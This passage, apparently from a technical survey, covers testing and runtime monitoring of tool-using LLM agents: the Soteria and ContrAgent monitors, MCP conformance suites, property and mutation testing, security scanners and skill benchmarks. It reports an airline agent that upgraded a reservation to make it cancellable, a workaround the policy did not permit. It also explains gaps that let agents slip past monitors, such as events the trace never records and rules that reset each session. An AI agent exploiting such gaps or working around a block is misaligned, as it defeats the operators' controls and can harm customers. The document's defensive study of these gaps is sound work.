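The best competing system reached 56.0% on the airline tasks and did no better than the unguarded agent on the other tasks. Soteria costs more in conversations because it makes a new plan at each turn. The monitor added very little time, and the median step took about 1 second with it instead of 2.5 because the agent had fewer mistakes to repair.

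Most of these figures come from one attempt per task. He and colleagues repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini and only three planning retries. Soteria's average success rate was 50.8% and AgentSpec's was 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. The large gains with Opus therefore may not extend to smaller models with fewer planning retries.

### What is proved and what is measured

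Xiao and colleagues sketch a proof that ContrAgent's live checking and later replay agree. If a complete trace satisfies the assumption and the guarantee is a safety property, the replay reports a violation exactly when some earlier part of the trace made one unavoidable. The proof sketch does not show that the contracts express the shop's policy.

Soteria uses Dafny to prove that a given plan follows the rules, assuming that each tool meets its contract and that any answers the plan requests from a language model meet their stated conditions. In an airline test with GPT-5.4-mini, 65 of 68 plans passed this check within the retry limit. For calls outside the plan, Soteria relies on the monitor instead.

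*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) proves, step by step, that its enforcer, Agent-C, keeps a trace compliant. Agent-C's rules can refer only to the results of earlier calls, so the result of the current call can't break them.

Task success and running time are measurements that depend on the model and the tasks. Soteria's lack of violations is partly guaranteed by its design, since its monitor blocks what the rules forbid and the test counts violations of the same rules. But a monitor can't force an agent to carry out duties such as reading a file back after writing it, so finding no violations of those duties is an experimental result.

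### Events that the trace doesn't show

A monitor checks only the calls and results that the framework records. If `issue_refund` enters each refund in the ledger twice but reports it once, the trace contains one refund and the automaton accepts the trace. As with a contract's postcondition, detecting the second entry would require checking the shop's own records.

Xiao and colleagues state that their counters rely on the framework to report events faithfully, and they treat protecting the record of those events as out of scope. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that rules about past calls require a reliable record of where each piece of data came from.

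The trace also covers only one session, because ContrAgent starts each session with an empty history. An agent could refund 1,000 cents on an order on Monday and another 1,000 on the same order in a new session on Tuesday without breaking the "at most once" rule. The tool's contract would still prevent refunds above the price, because it depends on the shop's permanent records. To enforce a limit of one refund ever, the shop has to store that limit in those records too.

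### Writing the rules

He and colleagues had a language model draft the formulas from each policy document, then checked them clause by clause. This took a few hours per benchmark and produced 24 to 41 rules. They corrected wrong formulas and added missing ones while auditing the results, so the rules weren't final before the test.

The printed formula for one of their retail rules is weaker than the sentence it came from, "Order must belong to the authenticated user." The formula requires an earlier profile lookup whose result lists the order, but it doesn't require the profile to be the authenticated user's. An agent that looked up another user's profile and then that person's order would satisfy it.

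Xiao and colleagues found that the main weakness of their library is missing rules. ContrAgent detected 75.1% of 5,435 recorded SOPBench traces with violations. Giving it perfect information about whether the forbidden action had succeeded raised this only to 75.4%, so they attribute the remaining misses to gaps in the rules. It detected only 54.7% of the 95 such traces from Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent in the live test. The 98% in the live test may therefore be a poor estimate of how much the same rules would catch elsewhere.

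A rule can also be correct but unimportant. The τ²-bench policies forbid an agent from writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn, and Claude 3.7 did this in at least 97% of the traces that reached the right outcome. When Xiao and colleagues required four successful attempts with no violations, Claude 3.7 scored 0% in all three domains, but it scored 59%, 26% and 19% when they left out the same-turn rule. An operator who saw only the 0% scores would learn little about whether the agent handles refunds safely.

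### What an agent does after a block

Blocking a bad call doesn't complete the customer's task. In the healthcare part of SOPBench, ContrAgent reduced the completion rate for permitted tasks from 90% to 83%. Xiao and colleagues report that the agent received the message and could have tried again, but didn't.

Soteria's plans are meant to solve this problem, and the agents recovered on the airline tasks. Adding the monitor to the verified plans raised GPT-5.4-mini's completion rate from 54% to 60%, while Gemini 3 Flash stayed at 62%. On Toolathlon, the unguarded Opus agent completed 30.2% of the tasks and the guarded one completed 18.6%. Most of the unguarded agent's completed tasks involved violations. Whether the guarded agent is better depends on how much harm those violations do, since skipping a directory listing is less serious than paying the wrong customer.

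A blocked agent may also reach the same result in another way that the rules permit. If the shop's monitor blocks a refund, the agent might send a voucher of the same value unless a rule covers vouchers too. An unguarded airline agent described by He and colleagues upgraded a reservation to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled it. They call this a workaround that the policy doesn't permit. Soteria would have stopped that run because the agent never checked whether any of the flights had already been flown. But the printed rules allow cabin changes and accept business class as grounds for cancellation, so an agent that upgraded the reservation, looked it up again and made the missing check could still cancel it. To prevent this, someone would have to add a rule that bases eligibility on the cabin class the reservation had before the agent changed it.

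## How components and frameworks are tested in practice

A monitor catches a bad call only when the agent is dealing with a customer, but developers can find many faults earlier by running a component, or the framework itself, on inputs they choose. The tests in this section don't use a live language model. If a test needs a model's output, the developer writes it in advance, so a failure is usually repeatable and an engineer can trace its cause.

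Every test needs an oracle, the reference used to judge whether a result is right. The oracle may be the protocol's specification, a contract or an older version of the same tool. A test can find only the faults that make a result conflict with its oracle.

### A tool that never pays

Suppose a supplier's refund tool consists of these two lines:

```python
def issue_refund(order_id, amount):
    return {"refund_id": "r_77", "refunded": amount}
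```

The supplier's refund tool reports every refund as paid but never moves money. A protocol conformance test would probably not catch this, because it checks only whether a server's messages follow MCP's rules. Docs.rs' *mcp-tester 0.7.0* documents an unofficial tester with four checks on tools. The tester requests the tool list, inspects the schemas, calls a tool that exists and calls one that doesn't. The supplier's server can pass all four, because its definitions are valid, its result fits the output schema, and it returns an error for an unknown tool name.

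The test is still useful, since an agent can't use a server that sends malformed messages. But the shop should run it on a test copy of its own server, because a trial call to the real `issue_refund` could pay out an actual refund.

### The official conformance suite

Socket's *@modelcontextprotocol/conformance* describes the conformance suite that the MCP project maintains. To test a server, the suite connects to it as a client, sends requests and checks the responses. To test a client, it starts a test server, runs the client against it and checks the messages they exchange.

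The suite's main use is to grade software development kits (SDKs), the libraries that developers use to build servers and clients. According to Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers*, a kit must pass 100% of the tests for Tier 1 and 80% for Tier 2, not counting tests of experimental features or tests whose correctness is in dispute. If a Tier 1 kit fails any test continuously for four weeks, the project may move it down a tier. The kits for TypeScript, Python, Go and C# are in Tier 1, and Model Context Protocol announced that all four supported the July 2026 revision on the day of its release.

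That revision was the first to require conformance tests, as Carleton (2026) notes in the announcement of a conference talk. Model Context Protocol's *Conformance tests required for final SEPs* says that before a change to the protocol's observable behaviour becomes final, someone must add a test scenario for it, and the reference implementation must pass. A separate file lists every "must" and "should" in the change, each with either a check or a reason for omitting one. Breaking a "should" produces only a warning. The project introduced the rule because developers of different kits had to work from English prose, and later tests sometimes showed that two supposedly compliant kits disagreed.

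Behaviour counts as observable if the program at the other end of the connection can detect it, for instance from a message, an HTTP status code or a local program's exit code. A transfer between bank accounts isn't observable in this sense, so the suite can't distinguish the two-line tool, which makes no payment, from one that does.

The Model Context Protocol project planned to grade each kit by testing an example server, not the servers that companies build with it. A Tier 1 rating therefore shows that the shop's library handles messages correctly, but not that its refund tool works. Carleton was also due to introduce a hosted version of the tests for deployed clients and servers in his talk, but these also test only the use of the protocol.

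A project can also run the suite without passing all of it. Plain, a web framework, gives the suite a list of checks that its MCP package is expected to fail. The Hex project records its own results in *Conformance evidence*, with the exact version of the suite and the date, and calls the record "reproducible evidence, not certification". A claim of conformance is hard to interpret without the suite version and the list of expected failures.

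### Unit tests with a simulated payment provider

The two-line tool fails any test that checks whether money was transferred. A unit test runs one piece of code in isolation, with simulated services, often called mocks, in place of the real ones. The shop could replace the payment provider with a small program that keeps a list of transfers. The test then requests a refund of 2,999 cents and checks that the list contains exactly one transfer, for that amount.

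Testers can also make a simulated provider fail. For example, it could record a transfer of 2,000 cents but never respond. A second transfer in the list would then show that the tool paid again when it got no response, as if the first transfer had been refused.

This method can miss errors because the shop's developers decide how the simulated provider behaves. If the real provider cancels any transfer that the shop doesn't confirm within an hour, and the developers don't know this, every test passes but the customers never get their money. The shop can reduce this risk by regularly running the same tests in the provider's test environment.

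### Property-based tests

In a unit test, a developer chooses each input and writes down the expected result. In a property-based test, the developer writes a condition that must hold for all inputs, and a library generates the inputs. The contract of `issue_refund` is such a condition. This test, written for the Python library Hypothesis, generates an order's price and up to five refund requests:

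```python
@given(paid=integers(1, 10_000),
       amounts=lists(integers(-100, 12_000), max_size=5))
def test_refund_contract(paid, amounts):
    shop = SimulatedShop(paid)
    for a in amounts:
        before = shop.refunded
        ok = shop.issue_refund(a)
        proper = 0 < a <= paid - before
        assert ok == proper
        assert shop.refunded == before + (a if proper else 0)
```

The last two lines check both cases of the contract, proper requests and improper ones.

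Earlier, 200 calls on fresh orders missed the bug in the version of `issue_refund` that ignores previous refunds. This test finds it easily because it makes several requests on the same order. If two refunds on an order of p cents are each drawn at random from 1 to p, the probability that together they exceed the price is

(p + 1) / 2p,

or about one half. When the library finds a failure, it searches for a simpler one, here probably an order of 1 cent with two refunds of 1 cent. An engineer can see the fault in that example immediately.

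Random inputs are much worse at finding faults that depend on one exact value. Suppose the code has `amount >= remaining` where it should have `amount > remaining`, so it wrongly rejects a refund of the full remaining sum. On fresh orders of 3,000 cents, a random amount between 1 and 3,000 reveals this one time in 3,000. The chance that 200 such calls find it is

1 − (2999/3000)²⁰⁰ ≈ 6%,

and a 95% chance takes about 9,000 calls. Developers therefore have the generator include boundary values on purpose, such as the exact remaining sum and one cent more.

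Passing this test isn't a proof, and the test checks only the refunded total. The simulated environment would have to record every network connection to catch a tool that sends customers' addresses to an analytics company.

### Differential tests and fuzzing

A differential test runs two versions of a component on the same inputs and reports any difference in their results. It is useful when the shop rewrites `issue_refund` and has no written contract, because the old version supplies the expected results. Each version needs its own copy of the same records, or the first refund would change the result of the second. The comparison must also ignore values that may legitimately differ, such as `refund_id`.

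Regression tests, which check that a change hasn't broken anything that used to work, can use recorded calls as inputs. pkg.go.dev's *mcpharness* (2026) describes a toolkit that can record real sessions with servers written in Go for use in these tests.

A differential test can't find a bug that both versions share, and it also reports a difference when the new version fixes a bug. For example, if the old version ignores earlier refunds and the new one checks them, the test reports a difference for every overpayment the new version prevents. An engineer then has to decide which version is right, as with contracts inferred from faulty traces.

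Fuzzing means sending a program many unusual or malformed inputs and checking for crashes, endless loops and leaked internal errors. For `issue_refund`, a fuzzer might send an order number a million characters long or one that contains a quotation mark. If the quotation mark causes a database error, an attacker may be able to run database commands through that field. The fuzzer might also send the amount as 2999.0, which JSON Schema accepts as an integer although the tool's code may not.

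Fuzzing needs no contract because a crash is a fault whatever the tool is for. But without a contract it can't check whether the output is correct, so it would never find a fault in the two-line tool, which accepts every input and always returns promptly.

### A random draw from the registry

None of these tests can begin until the server starts. To find out how many servers do, Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, took a random sample of 400 from the official MCP registry in August 2026. The registry then listed 24,135 servers, and the sample came from the 7,258 active ones that people install from npm, a package registry for JavaScript, and run on their own computers. Afsar launched each sampled server once, without credentials or repairs, and called no tool that could change anything.

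| Outcome | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the opening handshake | 195 | 48.8% |
| Handshake failed | 150 | 37.5% |
| Needed credentials | 53 | 13.3% |
| Package unavailable | 2 | 0.5% |

Afsar describes the 150 failures as servers that never start, but treats 48.8% as a lower bound on the share that could start, because a single attempt can also fail due to a temporary fault or a slow installation. The probe also used the handshake that the July revision had just removed, so a server that supported only the new revision would have failed.

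Studies that choose their servers by hand may overstate how often servers work. Of 24 well-known servers that Afsar tested in the same way, 16 (66.7%) completed the handshake. Afsar presents the 17.9-percentage-point gap as the size of the selection effect, but with only 24 servers in the comparison, a gap that large could be due to chance.

The 195 working servers offered 2,766 tools, and none of the tools had a fatal schema error, such as a missing schema or an invalid type. Tools on the same server usually have the same author, so servers are the better unit to count. The 95% upper bound on the share of working servers with such an error is about 1.5%, so malformed schemas are rare in this part of the registry. Afsar checked only the tools' definitions, so the result doesn't show that their code follows the schemas.

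Safety annotations, MCP's optional hints about a tool's risks, were much less common. Of the 2,766 tools, 1,626 (58.8%) had none. Of the 194 servers with at least one tool, 72 had annotations on every tool and 122 had none, so server authors seem to decide once for a whole server. Clients have to assume the worst about most tools in the sample. Afsar didn't test whether the existing annotations were true.

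Locally run npm servers made up 30.7% of the registry in August, down from 35.1% in July, while servers that run only remotely had grown to about half. The sample is least informative about servers like the shop's, because a payment server normally requires credentials. Even if it had been drawn, it would have been among the 53 that Afsar couldn't examine.

### What agent projects test

In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) reviewed the code, configuration, documentation and tests of 157 open-source agent projects, each with at least 100 stars on GitHub.

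Controls were common. In 144 projects, plugins or MCP servers could give the agent new abilities, and 135 of these had some form of approval or authorization. Fewer, 98, had rules about which tools or actions to permit. Tests were less complete:

| Type of test | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional tests | 137 | 87.3% |
| Tests of security or safety | 95 | 60.5% |
| Evaluations, benchmarks or simulated attacks | 78 | 49.7% |
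| Prompt injection or other adversarial input | 8 | 5.1% |

Dai and colleagues conclude that tests rarely target boundary violations, adversarial input or failures over several steps. The counts support this most clearly for adversarial input. Most projects have some security tests, and a few have thorough ones. Browser Use, which lets agents operate a web browser, tests that a username in a URL can't bypass its list of permitted sites.

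A more typical weakness is that a project offers several routes to the same action but may control only some of them. The shop might require a supervisor's approval for large refunds in its chat interface, then add a nightly job that calls `issue_refund` directly. Tests of the chat interface would still pass. Dai and colleagues recommend defining controls by the action they protect instead of the interface, and giving each sensitive route a test that fails if someone removes the control.

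The study counts what is in a repository, so it includes tests that would never catch a bug. The reviewers used language models to help find relevant files but checked the results by hand. They didn't measure how often two reviewers would assign the same label.

### Coverage and mutation scores

Earlier surveys of agent testing mostly described the kinds of tests developers write, such as tests of single functions or whole systems. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the tests would catch in ten large open-source agents. It concentrated on the parts of the harness that depend on a model's output, such as the code that reads a tool call and determines how to handle it. On average, this code made up 22% of the lines and 32% of the branches (the points where the code can take different paths).

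Line coverage is the share of lines of code that the tests run. It can be high even when the tests are weak. The 200 calls on fresh orders reached 100% line coverage of the refund tool and tested both outcomes of its check, but they missed the overpayment bug.

Mutation testing measures whether tests notice faults. A program generates many mutants, like the ones used earlier to judge postconditions, each with one small change to the code, and runs the tests on every mutant. A test kills a mutant if it passes on the original code and fails on the mutant, and

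mutation score = mutants killed / mutants generated.

For the refund tool, one mutant might replace `amount > remaining` with `amount > paid`. All 200 tests would still pass, so it would survive. Adding one test with an earlier refund would kill it. A perfect score may be impossible because some changes don't affect the code's behavior. For whole numbers, `amount < 1` means the same as `amount <= 0`, so no test can distinguish them.

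These are the results for the code that depends on a model's output:

| Agent | Main use | Lines covered | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Code | Coding | 93% | 71% |
| Roo Code | Coding | 68% | 61% |
| OpenClaw | General | 57% | 53% |
| OpenHands | Fixing software issues | 55% | 42% |
| Aider | Coding | 54% | 35% |
| Browser Use | Web browsing | 28% | 25% |
| SWE-agent | Fixing software issues | 45% | 24% |
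| PR-Agent | Code review | 27% | 17% |
| GPT Researcher | Research reports | 11% | 4% |
| RD-Agent | Data-driven research | 5% | 4% |
| Average | | 44% | 34% |

On average, the tests missed about two-thirds of the artificial faults. In many cases no test ran the changed line, but in others a test ran it and still passed.

Xiong and colleagues also examined 700 decision points in this code. The tests tried every outcome for 26% of them and never reached another 50%. Full coverage was most common in the code that handles tool calls, at 38%. Schemas may make these tests easier to write, since they specify what a valid call looks like. The figure was 18% for error recovery and 14% for the code that coordinates the agent's steps. This is unfortunate for the shop, because the error-recovery code determines whether a lost response leads to a second refund.

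All ten projects simulate the language model in their tests, so simulation alone doesn't explain Kimi Code's high scores. Its developers wrote reusable helpers that produce realistic model responses, whole sequences of exchanges and local stand-ins for outside services. With these, a developer can test how an agent handles a lost refund response by changing one step in a prepared conversation. OpenClaw's simulations are more improvised, so its developers have to rebuild much of the set-up for each new case.

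### HarnessTester

Xiong and colleagues then built HarnessTester, which uses the language model GPT-5-mini to write the missing tests. It finds code that depends on a model's output and that no existing test reaches, generates a test for that code, then runs and revises the test. The prompts include instructions to respect the conditions that parts of the harness rely on when they exchange data. GPT-5-mini can also look up definitions in the project's code, for example to see which fields a simulated tool call needs.

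In two hours per project, HarnessTester raised line coverage of this code by an average of 26 percentage points. Without the help on conditions and definitions, the gain was about half as large.

To see whether HarnessTester's tests find real bugs, the researchers collected 250 bugs that developers had already fixed and that no test at the time could expose. They told each test generator which function or class the developers had changed, but not what was wrong. A generated test counted if it failed on the old code, passed on the repaired code and manual review confirmed that it exposed the same bug. HarnessTester found 43 of the 250 bugs, compared with 15 without its special help. The best existing generators, CoverUp for Python and Qodo Cover for TypeScript, together found 2.

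HarnessTester is clearly better than the alternatives, but it missed 83% of the bugs even though it was given the locations to search. Another seven tests met the first two conditions but were wrong. One broke the component's precondition by leaving out a required field of a tool call, then wrongly reported a bug because the component lacked behaviour that the project had never promised.

The current versions of the agents have no repaired code to compare with, so a person has to judge every failing test. Xiong and colleagues ran HarnessTester on 100 functions from each codebase, at a total cost of about $82, and inspected the failures. They identified 122 real bugs, of which 88 were new. Eleven of the new bugs were in Roo Code, whose repository no longer accepted reports. Developers confirmed 69 of the other 77.

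One of the confirmed bugs was in Browser Use, which removes passwords and other secrets before it saves a record of what the agent did. Its code searched text, dictionaries and simple lists, but not lists inside other lists. The generated test put a fake secret in a nested list, saved the record and found the secret in the file. A developer who tested the function with a single password would have missed the bug.

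### How reliable security scanners are

Operators who don't want to write tests can run a security scanner, a program that examines a server and reports possible dangers. For *Rethinking MCP Security*, Chen, An and colleagues (2026) collected 64,611 distinct MCP servers and got more than 37,000 running well enough to test, using AI agents to repair the ones that failed. Existing scanners rated 96.89% of servers as risky, but they often disagreed with each other. The researchers checked a sample of the alerts by hand and found that fewer than half were correct.

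Even without the manual check, a verdict that applies to nearly every server can't tell an operator much. By Bayes' rule,

P(risky | flagged) ≤ P(risky) / P(flagged) = P(risky) / 0.9689.

If half of all servers were really risky, a flag would raise the probability for a particular server from 50% to at most 51.6%.

Other scanners have produced very different results. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, collected 67,057 servers and ran their own scanner on part of the collection. The scanner reported exploitable vulnerabilities in 833 servers and suspicious tool descriptions in 18. Part of the difference may come from what each scanner counts as a risk, which an operator should check before comparing results.

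Scanners that use language models also produce many false alarms. In Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All*, an agent based on Google's Gemini examined the code of about 19,000 servers and flagged 17,558 possible vulnerabilities. A second agent removed the obviously made-up ones, which left just over 15,000. A third agent checked a random sample of 2,287 of these and kept 438. People then confirmed 93 of the 438, or 21%, according to ThreatCluster's repost of the report. That is about 4% of the random sample, though the true share could be higher because the third agent may have rejected some real vulnerabilities.

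Scanners also miss attacks. Researchers can measure how many by planting known faults, much as mutation testing does to evaluate a set of tests. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) describes 120 computer-generated malicious servers, ten for each of twelve kinds of attack. mcp-scan detected four, all with malicious instructions in their tool descriptions. It was designed mainly to find such attacks, whereas some of the planted ones were in a server's configuration or start-up code. The scanner may have improved since 2025, and an operator can easily check this by scanning a harmless test server with a few deliberate faults.

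## Testing skills and self-written tools with the agent in the loop

The shop's refund skill is a page of instructions that does nothing until a model reads it, so a unit test can't call it the way it can call `issue_refund`. The skill's effect depends on whether the agent loads it, how the model interprets it and which tools the framework offers. Testers therefore have to run a whole agent with the skill installed. They also run the same agent on the same tasks without the skill, because an agent that completes 80% of its refund tasks with the skill might do just as well without it.

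### Skill lift

For task i, let sᵢ be the share of successful runs with the skill and bᵢ the share without it. The skill lift over n tasks is the average paired difference:

lift = [(s₁ − b₁) + … + (sₙ − bₙ)] / n.

Suppose the shop tests its refund skill on five tasks, with four runs in each condition.

| Task | Successes without the skill | Successes with the skill | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
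| Lamp arrived broken | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | +0.50 |
| Order is more than 30 days old | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 | +0.75 |
| Customer already had a partial refund | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | +0.50 |
| Parcel never arrived | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | −0.50 |
| Customer only asks about a refund's status | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 |

The average success rate rose from 55% to 80%, but it doesn't show that one task got worse. When the parcel never arrived, the agent sometimes applied the instruction about photographs even though the customer had no lamp to photograph.

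Pairing removes differences in difficulty between tasks, but it doesn't remove chance. Suppose a skill has no effect and the agent succeeds half the time on a task. If the agent runs three times with the skill and three times without it, the number of successes is the same in only 20 of 64 equally likely cases, or 31%. The other 69% of the time, the useless skill appears to help or hurt. A result for one task therefore means little without many runs, but an average over many tasks is more reliable.

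Lift also depends on the agent. If a newer model completes 90% of the tasks without the skill, the lift can't exceed 10 percentage points, even if the skill is as good as before.

### What live trials add to structural checks

*Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (Kevin, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) describes ACES, an NVIDIA system that runs such trials. For each task, the skill's author supplies a request, a reference answer and a list of expected behaviours, such as asking the user before deleting anything. The skill should not handle some of the requests, which test whether the agent loads it too readily. ACES starts a fresh copy of the environment for each condition and records everything the agent does.

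The other installed skills stay the same in both conditions. If the target skill is the only one installed, the trial mostly measures the value of its instructions. Installing several plausible alternatives also tests whether the agent picks the right skill. A skill that does well alone but badly alongside alternatives probably needs a clearer name or description.

ACES also runs about fifty structural checks on a skill's opening fields, sections and length. Of 145 real skills, 94.5% passed by scoring at least 70 out of 100. A language model that graded the same documents for clarity passed 86.2%, but the two sets of scores barely agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.14 (1 would mean the same ranking and 0 no relationship). Among the 62 skills with both document scores and measured lift, neither score predicted lift, with correlations of −0.02 and −0.03. With so few skills, a weak relationship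 remains possible (the intervals run from about −0.27 to 0.23), but a high structural score clearly can't replace a trial.

The trials produced 947 scored pairs from 58 skills and four agent frameworks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average lift was 0.21. It was positive in 689 pairs, zero in 171 and negative in 87. These figures combine six metrics, one of which partly measures whether the agent read the skill's file. An agent without the skill can't read that file, so part of the lift would appear even if the skill didn't help. The lift was 0.18 on the two metrics that measure only the outcome. Language models assign those scores, and Kevin and colleagues have not yet compared them with people's judgements.

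An author can use the recordings to find out why a skill failed. In some runs the agent never loaded the skill, which points to a poor description. In others it loaded the skill but misused it. For example, one agent with an authentication skill found that login tokens were missing, but never gave the user the address for authorizing access and didn't repeat its check afterwards.

A trial measures only what its metrics cover. A public skill for cleaning transcripts passed all 11 structural checks. In a single trial, its script left a planted secret key in an intermediate file, and the agent removed the key only from the final file. Scores on the two outcome metrics were perfect with and without the skill. Only an extra check on the intermediate file found the key.

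Adding more skills can slow an agent down, too. In a separate test, the lift was about the same with one to 20 skills visible. With 50, the success rate fell to 55% and the average run took 1,290 seconds, up from 258 seconds with one skill.

### Skills written by people

In the ACES trials, the people who wrote the skills usually wrote the tasks as well, so the tasks may suit the skills. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tried to keep the two separate. Its 87 tasks cover eight fields, and contributors wrote the skills independently of the tasks. Reviewers rejected any skill that contained a task's file names, special numbers or expected outputs, because it would have given away the answer. The task text never mentions a skill, so the agent has to find it. A fixed program, not a language model, checks whether the result is right.

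Li and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model and framework, running each task three times in each condition. The skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. In one task, which was to identify river stations at risk of flooding, agents succeeded in 1.9% of runs without the skill and 68.5% with it, because the skill specifies the statistical method that the US Geological Survey uses and the function calls to compute it.

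The skills lowered the success rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, by at most 7.4 points. Typically the skill prescribed an elaborate method where a simple one would have worked, or a solver that the agent couldn't debug. Some of these small losses may also be due to chance, because each condition had only three runs. The benchmark's skills averaged 10.1 out of 12 for quality, compared with 6.2 for public skills, so the shop should expect less from a skill it downloads.

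A skill can also help one agent and hurt another. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ran the same 87 tasks with three models in each of three frameworks. On 32 tasks (37%), the skills raised the success rate in some of the nine combinations and lowered it in others. Chance produces some of these reversals, but the recordings also show agents struggling with procedures they could not carry out or adapt.

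Cheng and colleagues then looked at how to choose among published skills. For 23 tasks, they compared the benchmark's own skill with the five marketplace skills that a search ranked most relevant. In 23% of cases, a lower-ranked skill did better than the top-ranked one. Ranking the candidates by whether they supported the specific operations in the task raised the success rate of the top-ranked skill by 4 to 6 points.

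### Skills that agents write for themselves

SkillsBench includes a third condition, in which an agent writes the skill. One agent receives the task and Anthropic's standard skill for writing skills, with instructions to write a reusable skill without solving the task. A fresh agent then attempts the task with only that skill and none of the first agent's reasoning.

| Framework and model | No skill | Self-written skill | Human-written skill |
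|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The human-written skills raised the success rate by 18 to 25 points, while the self-written ones lowered it by 8 to 12. Li and colleagues examined some of the recordings to find out why. In 10 of 12 runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, the second agent never opened the skill. In a run with Claude Code, the first agent used up the trial before the second could produce anything.

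Where agents did use a self-written skill, they could inherit its mistakes. One such skill stated that the measurements in a 3D scan were in millimetres and included a conversion by a factor of 1,000. Both runs applied it without question and reported a mass that was wrong by that factor. The human-written skill warned against exactly this assumption. (The scan itself may have been ambiguous, since the benchmark's maintainers later changed the checker to accept millimetres as well.)

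These findings do not fully explain the drop. An unopened skill should not change the success rate, yet the rate fell by more than 11 points with Codex and Gemini CLI. The audited runs were also few, and they may not be typical because Li and colleagues chose them for the large differences between conditions.

Other experiments found much smaller effects. *Knowledge or Calculator?* (Bek, Bok and Sun, 2026) cites an earlier version of SkillsBench as finding that self-written skills brought little average benefit but no large loss. The switch to two separate sessions may explain part of the change. The task format SkillsBench was originally based on allowed only one continuous session, and an agent that writes a skill and solves the task in the same session still has its own reasoning in context, even if the skill is useless. However, the set of tasks also changed between versions, and nobody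 has tested the two designs side by side.

Bek and colleagues used a single session in their own study of financial work, such as constructing portfolios and checking them against a client's limits. Across eight models, the mean score was 0.366 without a skill, 0.371 with a self-written one and 0.528 with a human-written package. The self-written skills doubled the number of tokens, and their gain could be zero (95% interval −0.002 to 0.011). In a smaller follow-up with four models and no limit on document length, self-written skills raised the mean score by 0.039, and comparable human-written documents scored another 0.066 higher.

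Tested separately, the packages' documents added 0.056 and their executable tools added 0.195. Together they added 0.162, less than the tools alone, because agents had at most 12 turns and used some of them for reading. An agent that writes only prose for itself therefore lacks the more useful part of the package.

The scoring made the human-written skills look better than they were on some tasks. One task asked the agent to identify risks in a portfolio, and the scoring required four exact labels, which the skill's document listed word for word. After Bek and colleagues corrected the scoring to accept equivalent wording, the skill's gain on that task fell from 0.376 to 0.079 among the six models that ran reliably. Much of the original gain had come from knowing the expected labels rather than from better analysis.

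### Revising a skill after trial runs

In all of these experiments, the agent wrote its skill without finding out whether it worked. *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system that tests and revises skills. It starts with a generic skill that has no advice about the task. An agent with this skill attempts some training tasks. An optimizing agent then reads recordings of these attempts, works out what went wrong and writes one or two revised versions. It measures each version on a validation set and has a separate reviewer examine the change. It may write up to four versions of a skill.

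The optimizing agent follows written instructions, which are themselves a skill. Tao and colleagues first had the agent improve these instructions by the same method, then used the improved instructions to optimize a skill for each of 83 SkillsBench tasks. The results below are for GPT-6 Luna in Codex.

| Source of the skill | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No skill | 45.5% |
| Agent writes one before solving the task | 42.9% |
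| Anthropic's skill-writing skill | 48.0% |
| SkillEvolver, an earlier optimizer | 54.5% |
| People | 56.4% |
| Skill∞ with its original instructions | 55.9% |
| Skill∞ with its improved instructions | 60.7% |

The model, framework and tasks are the same in every row, so they can't explain the gap of almost 18 points between the skill written in advance and the optimized one. But the optimizer has other advantages, including being able to read recordings of failed attempts, choose among versions by their scores and get a review. Its instructions also direct it to read the training tasks' tests and, where useful, their reference solutions. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these advantages. The only ablation, a test with one part of the system removed, shows that the improved instructions are worth 4.8 points.

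The optimizer's access to the reference solutions matters when comparing its skills with those written by people, which had to pass a check for leaked answers. In a task on exporting the parts of a 3D scene, the optimizer learned which parts belong together from the program that generates the correct answers, and wrote the rule into the skill. This is legitimate if the rule applies generally, just as a shop's skill might include rules that someone derived from correctly handled refunds. But the more closely the training tasks resemble the test tasks, the less the result shows about how well the skill would work on new tasks.

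The lead over human-written skills is also uneven. The optimized skills did better in software, media and mathematics but worse in cybersecurity, science and finance. On five mathematics tasks, the success rate was 92% with optimized skills and 40% with human-written ones. Without those tasks, the overall lead shrinks from 4.3 points to about 1.2. The gain over having no skill is much larger, so the evidence that feedback helps is stronger than the evidence that the system writes better skills than people.

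### Deciding what to keep

An agent that stores its own tools and skills needs an admission test to decide whether a new component may enter its library. In Li's survey of skill libraries, admission and repair recur as important parts of systems that work. The system MUSE-Autoskill runs unit tests, while SkillOpt measures how much a skill helps on tasks that the agent didn't use to write it.

The first step in testing code is to run it. Before the shop's agent stores `refund_damaged_item(order_id)`, the framework can call the function on a few orders in a test copy of the shop and compare the ledger with the expected refunds. This catches crashes, misspelled field names and many wrong amounts. Testing whether the agent will later call the function at the right time requires trials with the agent itself.

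Counting how often an agent uses a skill is a poor substitute for such trials. In the benchmark SkillFlow-Bench, agents discover, repair and reuse skills over a series of tasks. Li reports that agents in this benchmark may use a skill often without benefiting from it.

For written instructions, a common rule is to accept an edit only if the success rate on held-out tasks rises. With few tasks this rule accepts many useless edits. Suppose the agent completes 5 of 10 held-out tasks with the shop's current skill. It then tries four edits, none of which makes any difference, so that its true success rate is always 50%. Each edit has a 37.7% chance of reaching 6 or more, and the chance that at least one does is

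1 − 0.623⁴ ≈ 85%.

The agent would then store an edit that did nothing and record a higher success rate. Like the prompt versions discussed earlier, the chosen edit needs a fresh test. To check that an edit hasn't broken tasks that used to work, the agent can use the non-inferiority test from the discussion of replacements.

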